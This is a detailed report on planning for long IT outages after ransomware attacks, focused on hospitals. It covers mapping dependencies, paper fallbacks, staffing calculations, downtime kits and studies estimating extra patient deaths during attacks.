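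The best way to find out which systems a service depends on is probably to follow one real job from start to finish with the people who do it. In a hospital, a blood test starts with a nurse printing a bar-code label for the tube. In the laboratory, a technician opens the door with a badge and loads the tube into an analyzer, which uses the bar code to select the tests. A doctor logs in to read the result. If it is dangerously abnormal, the technician also phones the ward. The analyzer might keep working through an outage, but the test also needs a label printer, an order system, a door lock, a login server and a telephone, all of which may be on the network that has failed.

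For each item, the planner then asks what it needs, and repeats the question for each answer until reaching something that works with the network unplugged.

**Login servers.** *The New Digital Fragility* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a large company whose login service attackers flooded with traffic in early 2024. Its data was intact, but employees could not log in and customer services failed in several regions. Chatterjee does not name the company, so the details are hard to check, but the mechanism is common. It can also disable a fallback. A laptop holding an offline copy of the records is useless if it needs the dead server to check the password. The laptop needs a local account, with the password in a sealed envelope nearby.

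**Telephones.** Many desk phones that run over the office network also get their power through the network cable, so they go dead when technicians switch the network off. Mobile phones help only if someone has the numbers, and many staff don't know their colleagues' numbers because they have always looked them up on a computer. A phone line kept for emergencies is also worth checking, since phone companies in several countries are retiring copper lines and the replacement may need a working internet connection.

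When label printers are down, staff must write a name and number on every tube and type the tests into the analyzer. This is slow, and two patients with the same surname can easily get each other's results. Printing number-only labels in advance removes much of the risk. The nurse sticks one label on the tube and another with the same number on the paper form.

Some electronic door locks store their own list of valid badges, so they keep opening for existing staff when the server is down. They may not accept new badges, though, which would lock out extra people who come in to help, and staff can't cancel a lost badge. Other locks need the server for every opening. The planner should find out which type is on the medicine store and the server room, who holds the metal keys, and whether the keys still fit.

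Some programs contact a license server when they start and stop at once if they can't reach it. Others keep running for a grace period of days or weeks. These will pass a test in which someone unplugs the network cable for an afternoon, but could fail in the third week of a real outage. Drifting clocks and expiring security certificates cause similar delayed failures. The planner can ask the software company in writing how long the program runs without contact. If there is a spare machine, a better test is to leave it disconnected from the network for six weeks.

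Some dependencies are circular. For example, a technician may need a password to restore a backup, but the password is stored in a program that will not work until the backup is restored. An encrypted laptop may need a recovery key that is stored on the server the laptop was meant to replace. Keeping printed copies of the password and key in a safe easily solves these problems, but someone has to notice them first.

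Outside suppliers are harder to trace. Mehta and colleagues found that firms know much less about their suppliers' suppliers, and that most don't know who supports the companies they buy from. A small institution won't be able to map all of that, but it can list the outside companies that each essential service needs in its first week and decide what staff would do if each one became unavailable. For payroll at the charities that banked with CAF Bank, the answer might have been as simple as a second bank account with a month's wages in it.

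### Plans on paper

Continuity plans themselves often depend on computers in ways that are easy to miss. Rob Derbyshire, technology chief of a British communications company, said in SC Magazine UK's *The NCSC's Warning To UK Firms* that many firms still keep their plans on shared drives and SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. In a bad attack, those go down along with laptops and email.

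The NCSC gave this problem a prominent place in its October 2025 annual review. It advised organizations to store their plans on paper or offline, and to include in them analog workarounds and a way for teams to communicate without work email, according to the BBC's *Cyber attack contingency plans should be put on paper, firms told*. The advice covers the plan and does not imply that every firm should do its daily work on paper. A firm could keep a printed plan for switching to a second computer system.

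On October 13, 2025, ministers also wrote to the heads of leading companies. In the UK government's *Ministerial letter on cyber security* (2025), they asked companies to make cyber risk a matter for the board, sign up for a free NCSC warning service, require basic security certificates from their suppliers, and "plan and exercise" how they would keep operating and rebuild after a destructive attack. The BBC and Infosecurity Magazine's *Senior Execs Falling Short on Cyber-Attack Preparedness, NCSC Warns* both reported that the letter strongly recommended physical copies of plans, but the text on the government's website, which it updated on October 14, does not mention paper.

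None of this is compulsory, and nobody checks whether companies do it. The ministers asked companies only to confirm that they had received the letter and to name a senior contact. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), a second letter from two of the same ministers, this time to all businesses, repeated the request to plan and rehearse but also did not mention paper. British banks have to show a regulator that they have thought about disruption, while the government has only asked supermarkets and breweries to plan for it.

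A useful printed plan is short. Gemma Moore of the security firm Cyberis told SC Magazine UK that it should set out people's roles, the critical processes, and how decisions move up to senior managers. It should also say who can order a shutdown at night, and give the mobile numbers. Every copy needs a date on the cover and someone responsible for replacing it, because staff will waste the first hour if the plan names a manager who left two years ago. Passwords should be kept separately and locked away.

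### Paper or an isolated digital backup

For services that must continue, the planner usually has to choose between paper and an isolated digital backup, a second computer system that keeps its own copy of the records and stays off the main network. The ratings below are judgments based on how each option works.

| | Paper | Isolated digital backup |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, and only one person can hold a form at a time | Close to normal for looking things up; slower for new work unless the system accepts entries |
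| Error | Unreadable writing, copying mistakes, no automatic warnings | Old information that looks current |
| Training | Everyone must know the forms, including people who have never used them | A few people must know how to start it, and one must be on shift |
| Cost | Cheap to store, expensive to use | Expensive to keep ready, cheap to use |
| Exposure to the same attack | None, if the forms and instructions are already in print | Low while unplugged, but every update opens a connection |

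The backup in the last row is the hardest to get right because it goes out of date while unplugged. If staff update it once a day, its records are on average 12 hours old when an outage begins. Hourly updates would cut that to half an hour, but would connect the backup to the main network 24 times a day, possibly while an intruder is inside. One compromise is to copy only the information, as plain documents, and never whole programs, which can carry malware. Another is to use storage that nobody, including administrators, can alter after the data is written.

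Many banks have bought this kind of protection. The FCA reports that firms have invested in separate protected copies of their data, backups that can't be altered, and standby data centers. A protected copy shortens the repair, but the bank can't use it to serve customers until it has a working system to load it onto. A standby center can serve them if the attacker hasn't reached it too.

An isolated backup should show the time of its last update on every page, because nothing else on the screen would warn a nurse that a dose is out of date. An illegible handwritten dose is safer in this respect, since the nurse can see the problem and ask.

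For hospitals, Mehta and colleagues recommend combining plans to restore digital systems with paper routines for medication, admissions and emergency care. Adding an isolated backup computer to the paper routines is probably the best choice for most institutions that can afford it. Staff can look up existing records on the backup and write new ones on paper. An institution that can afford only one should start with paper for the services with the shortest time limits, since staff can use it immediately and don't need someone who knows how to start the backup.

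### Counting the people and supplies

Suppose the hospital laboratory reports 1,000 results a day, and paper adds three minutes to each, for writing the result down, checking it and phoning it through:

1,000 results × 3 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 extra staff hours a day

50 hours ÷ 7.5-hour shifts ≈ 6.7, or about seven people a day

If the laboratory handles only the urgent 30%, it reports 300 results:

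300 results × 3 minutes = 900 minutes = 15 extra staff hours a day

15 hours ÷ 7.5-hour shifts = two people a day

The laboratory runs seven days a week, but its staff each work five. Covering every day therefore takes about ten extra people for the full load, or three for the urgent results, not counting cover for illness or holidays.

Results also arrive unevenly. If 40% of them come between 7 and 10 in the morning, the full load creates 20 hours of extra work in those three hours, which takes seven people writing at once. The afternoon and night shifts would need about two people each, so the total is nearer 11 people a day than seven. Handling only urgent results, with the same morning peak, would take about four. The FCA makes banks plan for peak demand for a similar reason.

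Postponing the routine tests also frees the people who normally do them. Suppose a result takes four minutes of staff time normally and seven on paper. The laboratory's usual 1,000 results need about 67 hours of work a day, but 300 results on paper need only 35. It may not need to bring in anyone new, as long as the freed staff know the paper routine and are there in the morning. As the outage goes on and postponed tests become urgent, the existing staff could handle up to about 570 results a day on paper, or 57% of the normal load. Beyond that, the laboratory will need outside help.

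These estimates depend on the three-minute figure, which someone should check by timing about 20 real samples. At five minutes, the full load would take 83 extra hours of work, or 12 people instead of seven. The calculation also leaves out staff time on the wards. If one of the three minutes is a phone call, someone on the ward spends that minute listening, which adds almost 17 hours a day across the hospital at full load.

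At one form per result, six weeks of urgent results takes 12,600 forms, and six weeks of all results takes 42,000. A hospital that plans to photocopy forms during the outage should check whether its copiers need the network.

The same figures can help in choosing a fallback. Suppose an isolated system would cut the extra time from three minutes to one, staff cost $40 an hour, and the system costs $60,000 a year to keep ready. At full load, it would save about 33 hours of work, or $1,333, per day of outage, so it would need 45 days of use a year to pay for itself in wages. If used only for urgent results, it would need 150. The reason to buy it would therefore have to be that it reduces mistakes, or that the extra staff can't be found at any price.

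The planner then has to list by name the people each department is counting on, because several departments may have counted the same people. For example, the laboratory, the pharmacy and the X-ray department may all expect the same two porters to carry their paper. If the laboratory needs four people on a Sunday and can name only two, it must lower its minimum service level, find a faster fallback, or train two more people.

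## Running a hospital on paper

A hospital can usually get one department, such as the laboratory described in the last section, working on paper within hours. Replacing the links between departments is harder. On a normal day, the computer sends a doctor's order to the pharmacy, the laboratory and the X-ray department at once, and warns the doctor if the patient is allergic to the drug. On paper, someone has to carry each message, and nobody gets a warning if one goes missing.

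### Four outages

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the public health service, switched off all its computer systems on May 14, 2021, after criminals set off ransomware in the early hours. Staff lost patient records, laboratory and imaging systems, email and networked phones all at once. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned, reports that emergency care continued, but 31 of the 54 acute hospitals announced that morning that they were canceling at least some services. A month later, about half of the HSE's applications were working again.

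PwC found that HSE planners had prepared for storms, epidemics and serious accidents, which bring extra patients while the computers keep running, but not for losing all their computer systems for weeks. Technicians had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, and the HSE didn't formally put patient care at the center of the recovery until day 11. Some hospital staff complained that the HSE had cut off national systems without considering how much the hospitals depended on them. Disconnecting the systems quickly was probably right, for the reasons CISA gives, but the hospitals should have known in advance what they would lose.

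Ascension, a Catholic health system with 140 hospitals in at least 10 US states, suffered a ransomware attack on May 8, 2024. The next day it said its care teams were "trained for these kinds of disruptions," and in June a vice president said he was confident that they were still providing quality care. But doctors and nurses in three states, among more than a dozen interviewed for KFF Health News' *Experts*, described late or lost lab results, medication errors and missing safety checks. Marvin Ruckle, a nurse in Wichita, Kansas, said he had received no training for a cyberattack. On June 14, 37 days after the attack, Ascension said it had restored its electronic records across the network.

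The reporters couldn't check these accounts against patient records because of privacy law. Many of the witnesses were anonymous, and some of the others belonged to a union that was pressing Ascension to hire more nurses. The accounts therefore can't be used to count errors. But people in different states described errors that happened in much the same way, and Ascension declined to answer questions about them, so the accounts are reasonable evidence of how errors happen when hospitals work on paper.

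Johnson Memorial Health, in Franklin, Indiana, is a much smaller case. Its managers learned of an attack at 3 a.m. on October 1, 2021, and decided not to pay the $3 million ransom. According to KFF Health News' *What One Hospital’s Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients*, staff kept medical records on paper for a month, and the hospital took nearly six months to return to near-normal operations.

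On a Saturday in February 2024, attackers encrypted the data of a children's hospital in Romania and reached others through Hipocrate, a widely used hospital management system. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Attack Knocks 100 Romanian Hospitals Offline*, citing the national cyber agency, reports that 26 hospitals had their data encrypted. More than 100 facilities were affected, so most of them were working offline even though their own data had not been encrypted.

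### Admission

Suppose Mary Byrne, 78, falls at home and breaks her hip in the second week of an outage like these. Normally, a clerk would type in her name and date of birth, find her hospital number and print a wristband with a bar code. Without the computer, the clerk takes the next number from a list of emergency numbers and writes it on Mary's wristband and on every form.

Irish services gave patients temporary numbers in 2021, and then had to match them to the patients' existing records. The Mater hospital in Dublin also keeps emergency numbers for when its system is down. But according to *Reports into IT failure at Mater hospital in Dublin*, a number only lets staff track the patient through the building and doesn't replace lost documents, including the patient's medical file.

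Writing out a wristband takes a minute or two. The larger problem is that the clerk can't tell whether the patient already has a file, or where it is. Names also identify patients less reliably than numbers do. An Ascension nurse told KCUR (2024) that a newly admitted patient had arrived with the paperwork of someone else with the same first name. Staff can catch such mix-ups by asking patients to say their full name and date of birth, and comparing the answer with the wristband and the form. Asking "Are you Mary Byrne?" is much less reliable, because a confused or frightened patient may say yes to the wrong name.

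The clerk should ask about allergies next, with more care than usual. For *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies and collected Reddit posts by patients and staff. In one of the studies, if staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to pick it up later on the ward. Blood thinners could make Mary bleed heavily in surgery, and the review also mentions the danger of missing them in older patients with fractures.

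Mary may not remember which medicines she takes. Her daughter can bring in the pill boxes, and her usual pharmacy, if its computers work, can probably give a more accurate list than either of them. The admission form should record who supplied each answer, so that a doctor on the ward knows whether "no allergies" came from a pharmacist or from Mary while she was in severe pain.

How much an offline copy of the records would help depends on what is in it. Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023), in *A resilient workforce*, held focus groups with 36 health workers after the cyberattack on Ireland's health service. The backups there held only basic data from the last 7 to 15 days, which quickly became irrelevant. A copy like that won't include a patient who was last in the hospital two years ago. For an emergency department, a one-page summary for each patient the hospital has ever treated, with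 allergies, medicines and major illnesses, would be more useful than the full records of recent patients.

### Orders, results and images

The doctor now wants blood tests, an X-ray and pain relief for Mary, which means three forms and someone to carry them. At an Ascension hospital in Austin, Texas, staff wrote orders by hand and took them to each department, according to GBH's *How the Ascension cyberattack is disrupting care at hospitals* (2024). Kris Fuentes, a nurse there, said medicines and laboratory results were taking longer to arrive.

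Handling results by hand adds the most work at large laboratories. The University of Vermont Medical Center's main laboratory ran about 8,000 tests a day when attackers struck in 2020, and Fortune (2020) reports that employees printed or hand-wrote the results and carried them to specialists. The hospital also gathered every fax machine it could find. At the three extra minutes per result assumed in the last section, 8,000 results would add 400 hours of work a day and require about 53 extra staff, which few hospitals could find.

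Lost paper orders are harder to notice than delayed ones. For the first hour or two, a lost order looks the same as one the laboratory is working on. The nurse who wrote it has other patients, and the laboratory doesn't know it is missing. An emergency nurse at an Ascension hospital in Michigan said that a woman with low blood sugar died after staff waited four hours for laboratory results that never came. People outside the hospital can't tell whether the results would have saved her.

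Wards can spot missing orders with a log. One person writes down each order, when it was sent and when the result is due. Another checks the log every half hour and walks to the laboratory if a result is overdue. Carbon copies, which Irish staff went back to using, also help because the ward still has a record of the order if the runner loses the original.

Results can also go to the wrong patient. In one study reviewed by Straw and colleagues, laboratory staff described more specimens with wrong names and case numbers during an attack. A technician can notice the error only if the tube and the form disagree. If a nurse puts the wrong patient's details on both, the laboratory will probably report a result for the wrong person with no sign of a mistake. Labeling the tube at the bedside, immediately after taking the blood, prevents most of these mistakes.

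Mary's X-ray then has to reach someone who can interpret it. In October 2026, Community Medical Center, a 24-bed hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, had ambulances take critical patients elsewhere because it was struggling to send images to radiologists. DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) notes that a Missouri hospital had partly closed to critical patients for the same reason in August. If a radiologist is in the building, they can read the image on the scanner's own screen. A hospital that relies on radiologists elsewhere needs a separate connection or a nearby hospital that will take the patient, and should find out before an attack which of these it has.

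Irish radiology staff printed images on film, as their predecessors had done. Mary's surgeon could use a print, but might not have the digital templating software that surgeons use to choose the size and position of a hip implant. The review lists the loss of this software as a problem for orthopedic patients. Mary's old X-rays may also be unavailable.

### Medicines and blood

On a normal day, a patient's dose of morphine passes several checks. Software looks for allergies and unusual doses, a pharmacist reviews the order, a locked cabinet releases the drug, and a nurse scans the packet and the patient's wristband. On paper, the doctor writes the dose on a chart, and the pharmacist sees it only if somebody brings a copy. The cabinet may need a key, and two people have to check the chart because the nurse can't use the scanner.

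Most of the Ascension accounts come from this step. Ruckle nearly gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because he found the medication record hard to read correctly. Lisa Watson, an intensive care nurse in Wichita, nearly gave a critically ill patient the wrong medicine because she couldn't scan it, and said, "My patient probably would have passed away had I not caught it." Melissa LaRue, a nurse in Baltimore, said staff caught a wrong dose of blood pressure medicine on the third check. In Detroit, according to an emergency doctor, a man received a narcotic meant for another patient, his breathing slowed, and staff had to put him on a ventilator.

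Three of these four errors did no harm, but that is weak evidence of how often staff catch mistakes, because reporters hear only about errors that somebody noticed.

The paper chart can remove some of the risk if it has separate printed boxes for the dose and the unit, because "5.0 mg" in poor handwriting looks like "50 mg." For high-risk drugs, a second nurse should work out the dose without seeing the first nurse's answer, because a nurse asked to check a figure will usually agree with it. Intensive care units need this check most, since their staff often leave dose calculations to computers.

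If Mary needs blood during the operation, the danger is a mislabeled sample tube. If the tube holds another woman's blood, the laboratory will send a bag matched to that woman, and incompatible blood can kill. Taking a second sample at a different time gives the laboratory a chance to notice a mismatch. The technician then writes Mary's emergency number and the bag's own number on a form that travels with the bag, and two people compare the bag, the form and her wristband at the bedside.

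Blood may also be hard to get. Straw and colleagues cite attacks that hit transfusion services and kept hospitals from treating major bleeding properly. In Reddit posts, staff described losing networked laboratory refrigerators, which affected the supply of blood products. The posts are anonymous and hard to verify, but a hospital can check in a few minutes whether its blood refrigerator opens without the network.

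### Handover and going home

One paper chart shows what Mary has been given and what is due next, and the pharmacist can't review it while it is in the operating room with her. After surgery, she moves to a ward where the nurses change shift two or three times a day and need that information at each change.

Irish hospitals tracked beds on whiteboards and in spreadsheets on offline laptops, and sent runners with samples and results. The recovery team listed these methods as risks because people could easily make mistakes with them. In one case, a surgeon phoned a family doctor to find a patient who was due for surgery, but surgeons had already operated on that patient.

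The simplest protection is for nurses to hand over at the bedside with the chart open. The outgoing nurse reads out the last dose of each medicine and the next one due, and both nurses sign. This takes several minutes per patient, but it also lets the incoming nurse check that the chart belongs to the patient in the bed.

Staff also lose the alarms that alert them when patients need help. Nurses in the Reddit posts described giving patients bells and whistles when the call alarms failed. At Johnson Memorial, staff elsewhere on the unit stopped getting notifications about the vital signs of mothers and babies in the labor rooms, so the hospital had to put a nurse in every room to watch the monitor. Staff also guarded the unit's doors because newborns' security bracelets had stopped working.

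When Mary goes home, she needs painkillers, a follow-up appointment and a letter for her family doctor. Relatives of surgical patients reported on Reddit that they couldn't get painkillers after discharge because electronic prescribing was down. A handwritten prescription works if the local pharmacy will accept it, so it's worth asking the pharmacy beforehand. Ward staff should also give Mary a copy of everything. One Irish hospital couldn't see its appointments and didn't know how to deal with people who arrived without their appointment letters. Mary's folder may be the best record of her operation for some time. When Ascension's systems came back, it warned that information from the outage might be missing until staff updated the records.

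### What gets worse after the first week

Some treatments, such as radiotherapy, can't be run on paper, because the machines work from a detailed digital plan of where to aim and how much radiation to give. When the HSE shut down its computers, its five radiotherapy centers stopped treating patients, and staff couldn't find out who the patients were to tell them not to come. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* reports that it took several days to resume treatment. Doctors reconstructed some very high-dose treatments from memory. One told Moore and colleagues, "We literally had only our memories to rely on," and still woke at four in the morning thinking about it.

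Other patients went to private hospitals, and once the machines were working again, staff treated people at weekends to make up for the gaps in treatment. As a fallback, services like this need a copy of the plans stored offline or an agreement with another center. For this reason, the Irish radiotherapy staff now always have a copy of the chart at hand.

Even when paper procedures work, they wear staff out. The Mater reports describe manual work at the hospital as manageable at first but unsustainable beyond one or two weeks. John Clark, a pharmacy manager at the University of Michigan health system, told KFF Health News that most emergency plans cover one to three days. In Ireland, PwC found that staff had designed most workarounds for the loss of a single system and could not sustain them through a long, total outage.

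The checks that keep patients safe are the first things a tired nurse will skip. Three weeks into the Ascension attack, a nurse near Detroit told Lyngaas, in *‘It’s putting patients’ lives in danger’*, that nurses at her hospital were each looking after five or six patients while charting on paper. At least 125 staff there signed a petition asking managers to temporarily reduce elective surgery and nonemergency admissions. If managers agree in advance how many patients per nurse will trigger this degraded mode, staff won't need to petition for it.

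### Do hospitals that still know paper cope better?

Some Romanian doctors have argued that their hospitals benefited in 2024 from having digitized only recently, because staff still remembered how to work on paper. If they are right, hospitals that have been digital for longer are in more danger.

The Romanian case alone can't show whether remembering how to work on paper helps staff cope with an outage, because the hospitals there had other advantages. Digital Health's *Over a hundred Romanian hospitals affected by ransomware attack* (2024) reports that they had recent backups, which limited the damage. Most of the facilities also had no encrypted data to recover, so they could reconnect without rebuilding their systems. If the outage was short enough, Romanian staff might have coped just as well even if none of them remembered working on paper.

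Ireland is a better test because the whole service went down on the same day and some parts were much more digital than others. PwC concluded that the services best able to keep going were arguably those that still used paper records. In the focus groups, one community worker called the effect on such services "negligible," while maternity staff had no patient histories at all. Many staff had never recorded anything on paper and had to learn from more experienced colleagues. PwC adds that staff new to paper risked missing information because the format was unfamiliar.

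This supports the Romanian doctors, but services that still used paper had kept their records as well as having staff who knew the forms. The Irish evidence can't separate the effects of these two advantages, and having the records may well matter more. The least affected services were also mostly in the community, where patients are less likely to need a blood result within the hour.

The Ascension nurses' accounts suggest that having staff who remember paper charts is not enough. Watson had used them for about half her career, but she said the outage was "by no means the same" because the hospital no longer had the old arrangements for getting orders to other departments. Fuentes, who also remembered paper, said it was like going back 20 years, but "not even with the tools we had then." A hospital that keeps its experienced nurses but not its forms, messengers and filing clerks has kept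 only part of its old system.

Any advantage a hospital gets from staff who have used paper records shrinks as those staff leave. Suppose 8% of nurses leave each year after a hospital gives up paper, and none of their replacements has used it. After ten years, about 43% of the nurses have used paper (0.92¹⁰), and after twenty, about 19%. The chance that a randomly chosen night shift of five includes nobody who has filled in a paper chart is about 6% after ten years and 35% after twenty. Romania's advantage, if it had one, will probably shrink in the same way.

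Hospitals should still use electronic records, which prevent errors every day, and PwC saw the success of the paper services mainly as a sign of how much modernization Ireland still needed. But staff who have never used paper records can't rely on memory, so their hospital needs forms that follow the order of the screens they know, printed instructions, and at least one person per shift who has practiced. Dorosti, Soheili and colleagues (2026) write in *Empowering the nursing workforce for cyber-resilience* that nurses often lack formal training for such an outage. The hospital also has to name people to carry paper in place of the messengers, and give them a route and a timetable.

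### What a downtime kit contains

A downtime kit is the box of forms and equipment that a ward opens when the computers fail. Hospital associations publish guides to downtime planning, such as the Greater New York Hospital Association's *Cyber Disruption Toolkit* (2024). The toolkit sets out separate actions for emergency managers, clinical teams, and departments such as finance and security. It tells hospitals to plan for extended downtime and to establish which systems an attack has affected. Hospitals are meant to adapt it to their own size and resources. The kit contents below are based on what went wrong in the outages above.

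| Item | Replaces | Guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency numbers, blank wristbands, numbered labels | Patient search and bar codes | Mixing up patients with the same name |
| Admission form with allergies, medicines and the source of each answer | The patient's record | An allergy that nobody asks about again |
| Drug chart with separate boxes for dose and unit, and space for two signatures | Electronic prescribing and scanning | Unreadable doses, the wrong patient |
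| Printed dose tables for high-risk drugs | Dose calculators | Arithmetic mistakes |
| Carbon-copy order forms | Electronic orders | An order that a runner loses |
| Log of orders with the time each result is due | Alerts | A result that never comes |
| Phone list, runners' routes and times | Directory and messaging | Departments that can't reach each other |
| Keys, handbells, a whiteboard | Electronic locks, call alarms, bed tracking | Locked medicines, patients nobody hears |

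A 30-bed ward that admits six patients a day needs 48 admission packs for the first three days, 30 for current patients and 18 for new ones. It also needs 90 observation sheets, one per bed per day. For six weeks, it needs 282 packs and 1,260 sheets. The ward needs to store only the three-day supply if the hospital keeps the rest centrally or has a printer that works without the network. The box should also hold a paper copy of the plan. In Ireland, staff often couldn't get at recovery instructions because there were no hard copies.

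The procedure should start with one named person declaring the downtime and recording the time. Until then, some staff will keep trying the computer while others start on paper. A patient's medicines may then be recorded partly on a screen and partly on a chart, and a nurse who checks only one could repeat a dose the patient has already had. A partial outage, in which some systems still work, carries the same risk. The plan should specify which record counts for each task, and staff should ignore or lock the other.

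In the first hour, nurses identify every patient on the ward, print or copy whatever records they can still reach, and write out a drug chart for each. A doctor has to check the new charts, because staff will repeat any error at every dose. Managers stop routine tests and decide which operations to postpone. They also need to give patients one consistent message. During the Irish attack, some hospitals told people to come in unless they heard otherwise, and others told them to stay at home unless someone called.

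If a hospital doesn't give staff a safe way to message each other, they will find their own. Irish staff used personal phones, WhatsApp and Gmail accounts. Three months after the attack, the HSE was telling them to stop using personal email and to delete the patient data they had stored. The Mater bought a separate messaging system for its clinical and operational teams. Such a system has to be set up on people's phones before an attack.

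By the third day, if nobody can say when the computers will return, the hospital should switch to a long-outage routine, with extra clerks and runners, limits on shifts and a daily decision about which postponed patients can't wait any longer. It should also declare a time for returning to the computers. Wards should probably switch back one at a time, with a nurse and a pharmacist comparing each patient's paper drug chart with the screen before anyone uses the screen to give a dose. Staff will need the paper records to update the computer system, and should keep them afterward, because a handwritten chart may be the only evidence of what a patient received.

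## Measuring the harm to patients when hospital systems fail

Nurses' accounts can show how a wrong dose reaches a bedside, but not how many patients come to harm. Economists have tried to find out by comparing death rates in attacked hospitals with death rates elsewhere. This can detect harm that nobody noticed at the time, but it can't identify the patients who were harmed. Hospital managers have tried reviewing incident reports one by one, which identifies patients but misses anything staff didn't notice or report.

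### Deaths among patients already in the hospital

The largest study, *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), linked Medicare hospital claims from 2016 to 2021 to the list of 374 health care attacks that Neprash's team had already compiled. Medicare is the US public insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, and its claims record whether each patient left the hospital alive. An earlier draft with the same title, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, counts 74 attacks that hit 163 hospitals.

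In the first week, attacked hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer Medicare patients, and patient numbers recovered within three weeks, according to the journal abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). According to the draft, emergency arrivals by ambulance fell by 26%, and the drop in admissions came entirely from unplanned ones. On average, hospitals seem to have kept their scheduled patients and sent emergencies elsewhere, roughly the opposite of what the nurses near Detroit petitioned for. Many outages last longer than three weeks, so some hospitals were probably treating a normal number of patients while still partly on paper.

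Death rates are harder to compare because a hospital that turns ambulances away ends up with a different mix of patients. The economists therefore focused on patients who were already there when the hospital discovered the attack, and compared them with patients who had arrived in the previous five weeks and had left or died before the attack.

Patients in bed on any given day are sicker than those who have already left, because sick people stay longer. At comparison hospitals that were not attacked, the death rate was 2.8 percentage points higher among patients still in bed than among those whose stays had ended. At attacked hospitals, this gap was 1.2 points wider. After adjusting for age, illness, intensive care and other differences, the economists put the extra gap at 1.27 points, their estimate of the harm the attack did.

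The comparison hospitals were in the same state but in a different hospital region, so they were unlikely to receive the attacked hospital's patients. As a check, the economists repeated the comparison with hospitals that attackers hit at least five weeks later.

| Version | Comparison hospitals | Extra deaths per 100 patients | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Same state, not attacked | 0.77 | 21% |
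| Draft | Attacked later | 1.2 | 36% |
| Journal, 2026 | Similar hospitals in the same state, not attacked | 1.27 | 34% |
| Journal, 2026 | Attacked later | 1.40 | 38% |

The "20 to 35 percent" in 2023 news reports came from the draft. The journal version replaces it with 34% to 38%. The economists seem to have limited the comparison group to unattacked hospitals that resembled the attacked ones, which probably explains why the lowest estimate rose so much.

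### A third more deaths, or one more in a hundred

The last two columns of the table describe the same deaths. In the journal version, 3.74% of all the patients in the main comparison died in the hospital:

Relative rise = 1.27 points ÷ 3.74% ≈ 34%

The 34% rise in deaths was a relative increase, equal to about 13 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, or one in 79. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that "dying in a hospital is still a really unlikely event."

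The relative increase also depends on the baseline death rate. The 3.74% average includes many people who had already gone home, while the patients in hospital during the attack were sicker. Adding the 2.8-point gap puts their normal death rate at probably around 6%, so their risk rose by something like a fifth. The percentage-point increase doesn't depend on the baseline, and it is the figure to multiply by a number of beds.

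A hospital with 100 such patients would normally expect about six to die before going home. During an attack, it would expect about seven. Staff on the wards could not tell from a difference that small whether the outage had killed anyone, so a hospital's impression that its patients came through safely is weak evidence.

The estimate is also uncertain, as statistics in the appendix by Neprash and colleagues imply a plausible range of about 0.4 to 2.1 extra deaths per 100 patients. When the researchers left out two large attacks, on Universal Health Services and Hackensack, the main estimate fell only to 1.15, but its range then barely included zero.

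Straw and colleagues report that the economists estimated a total of 69 to 76 Medicare deaths over the six years, or about one a month. The death rates imply that this covers roughly 5,400 patients who were already in the hospital when an attack began, with about one extra death per attack. The total leaves out patients with other insurance, and probably anyone who died because they arrived later or went elsewhere.

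### What the estimate can't settle

The draft found no rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. That count seems to include people who died in the hospital, so it should have risen too if the attacks had killed patients who would otherwise have lived for months. Perhaps some very ill patients died a few weeks sooner, or died on a ward because the paperwork for moving them to a hospice was slow. But deaths over a longer period are more common and vary more, which can hide a rise of one in a hundred. Until someone resolves this, planners should treat the rise in hospital deaths as real but be careful about saying how many years of life patients lost.

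The average also mixes serious outages with attacks that caused little disruption. In the draft, McGlave and colleagues looked separately at 31 attacks in which the press had reported diverted ambulances or delayed care, and found 1.3 to 1.9 extra deaths per 100 patients. A hospital planning for a complete shutdown should use a figure near the top of that range. The rise was larger for Black patients, at about 2.2 per 100. McGlave and colleagues note that other research has found the same pattern when hospitals are strained for other reasons. According to Straw and colleagues, the journal version also found larger effects in intensive care and among patients with several illnesses.

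The study provides little evidence about small hospitals. Only ten of the 148 attacked hospitals in the journal's summary table (about 7%) were critical access hospitals like Monadnock. The study also leaves out children, most adults under 65, and older people whose Medicare cover comes through a private plan. Neprash is now leading a study of rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients, according to *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026).

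For someone deciding what to put in a downtime kit, the biggest gap in the evidence is what caused the deaths. The claims data don't show whether a patient died because a nurse misread a paper drug chart or because a blood result came four hours late. If misread charts caused most of the deaths, a hospital should spend its money on better forms and second checks, but if late results did, it needs runners and a way to get scans read. Neprash and colleagues also had no measure of how well each hospital had rehearsed. Cutting mortality by even a few tenths of a percentage point would be worthwhile, but nobody knows whether drills do that.

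Some harm doesn't show up in death rates. Straw and colleagues cite a study of hip-fracture patients like Mary Byrne, in which the share who developed pressure sores in the hospital rose from 2.1% before a cyberattack to 3.1% afterward. In another study they review, visits to a cancer center for infusions such as chemotherapy initially fell by 63%. Any effect on those patients' survival might take years to appear, and by then it would be hard to connect to the attack.

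### Attacks with little measurable effect

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found no significant change in activity across the service during the week of the attack, but the infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day. The researchers found no difference in deaths.

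The WannaCry and Medicare results are compatible. WannaCry was over in less than 24 hours and most systems came back quickly, whereas systems at the hospitals in the Medicare study were often down for weeks. The WannaCry study also covered only deaths in emergency departments, while the Medicare deaths were among patients admitted to hospital. The WannaCry result suggests that a hospital can get through a short outage without a visible rise in emergency department deaths, but it doesn't show what happens in the second week of a long one.

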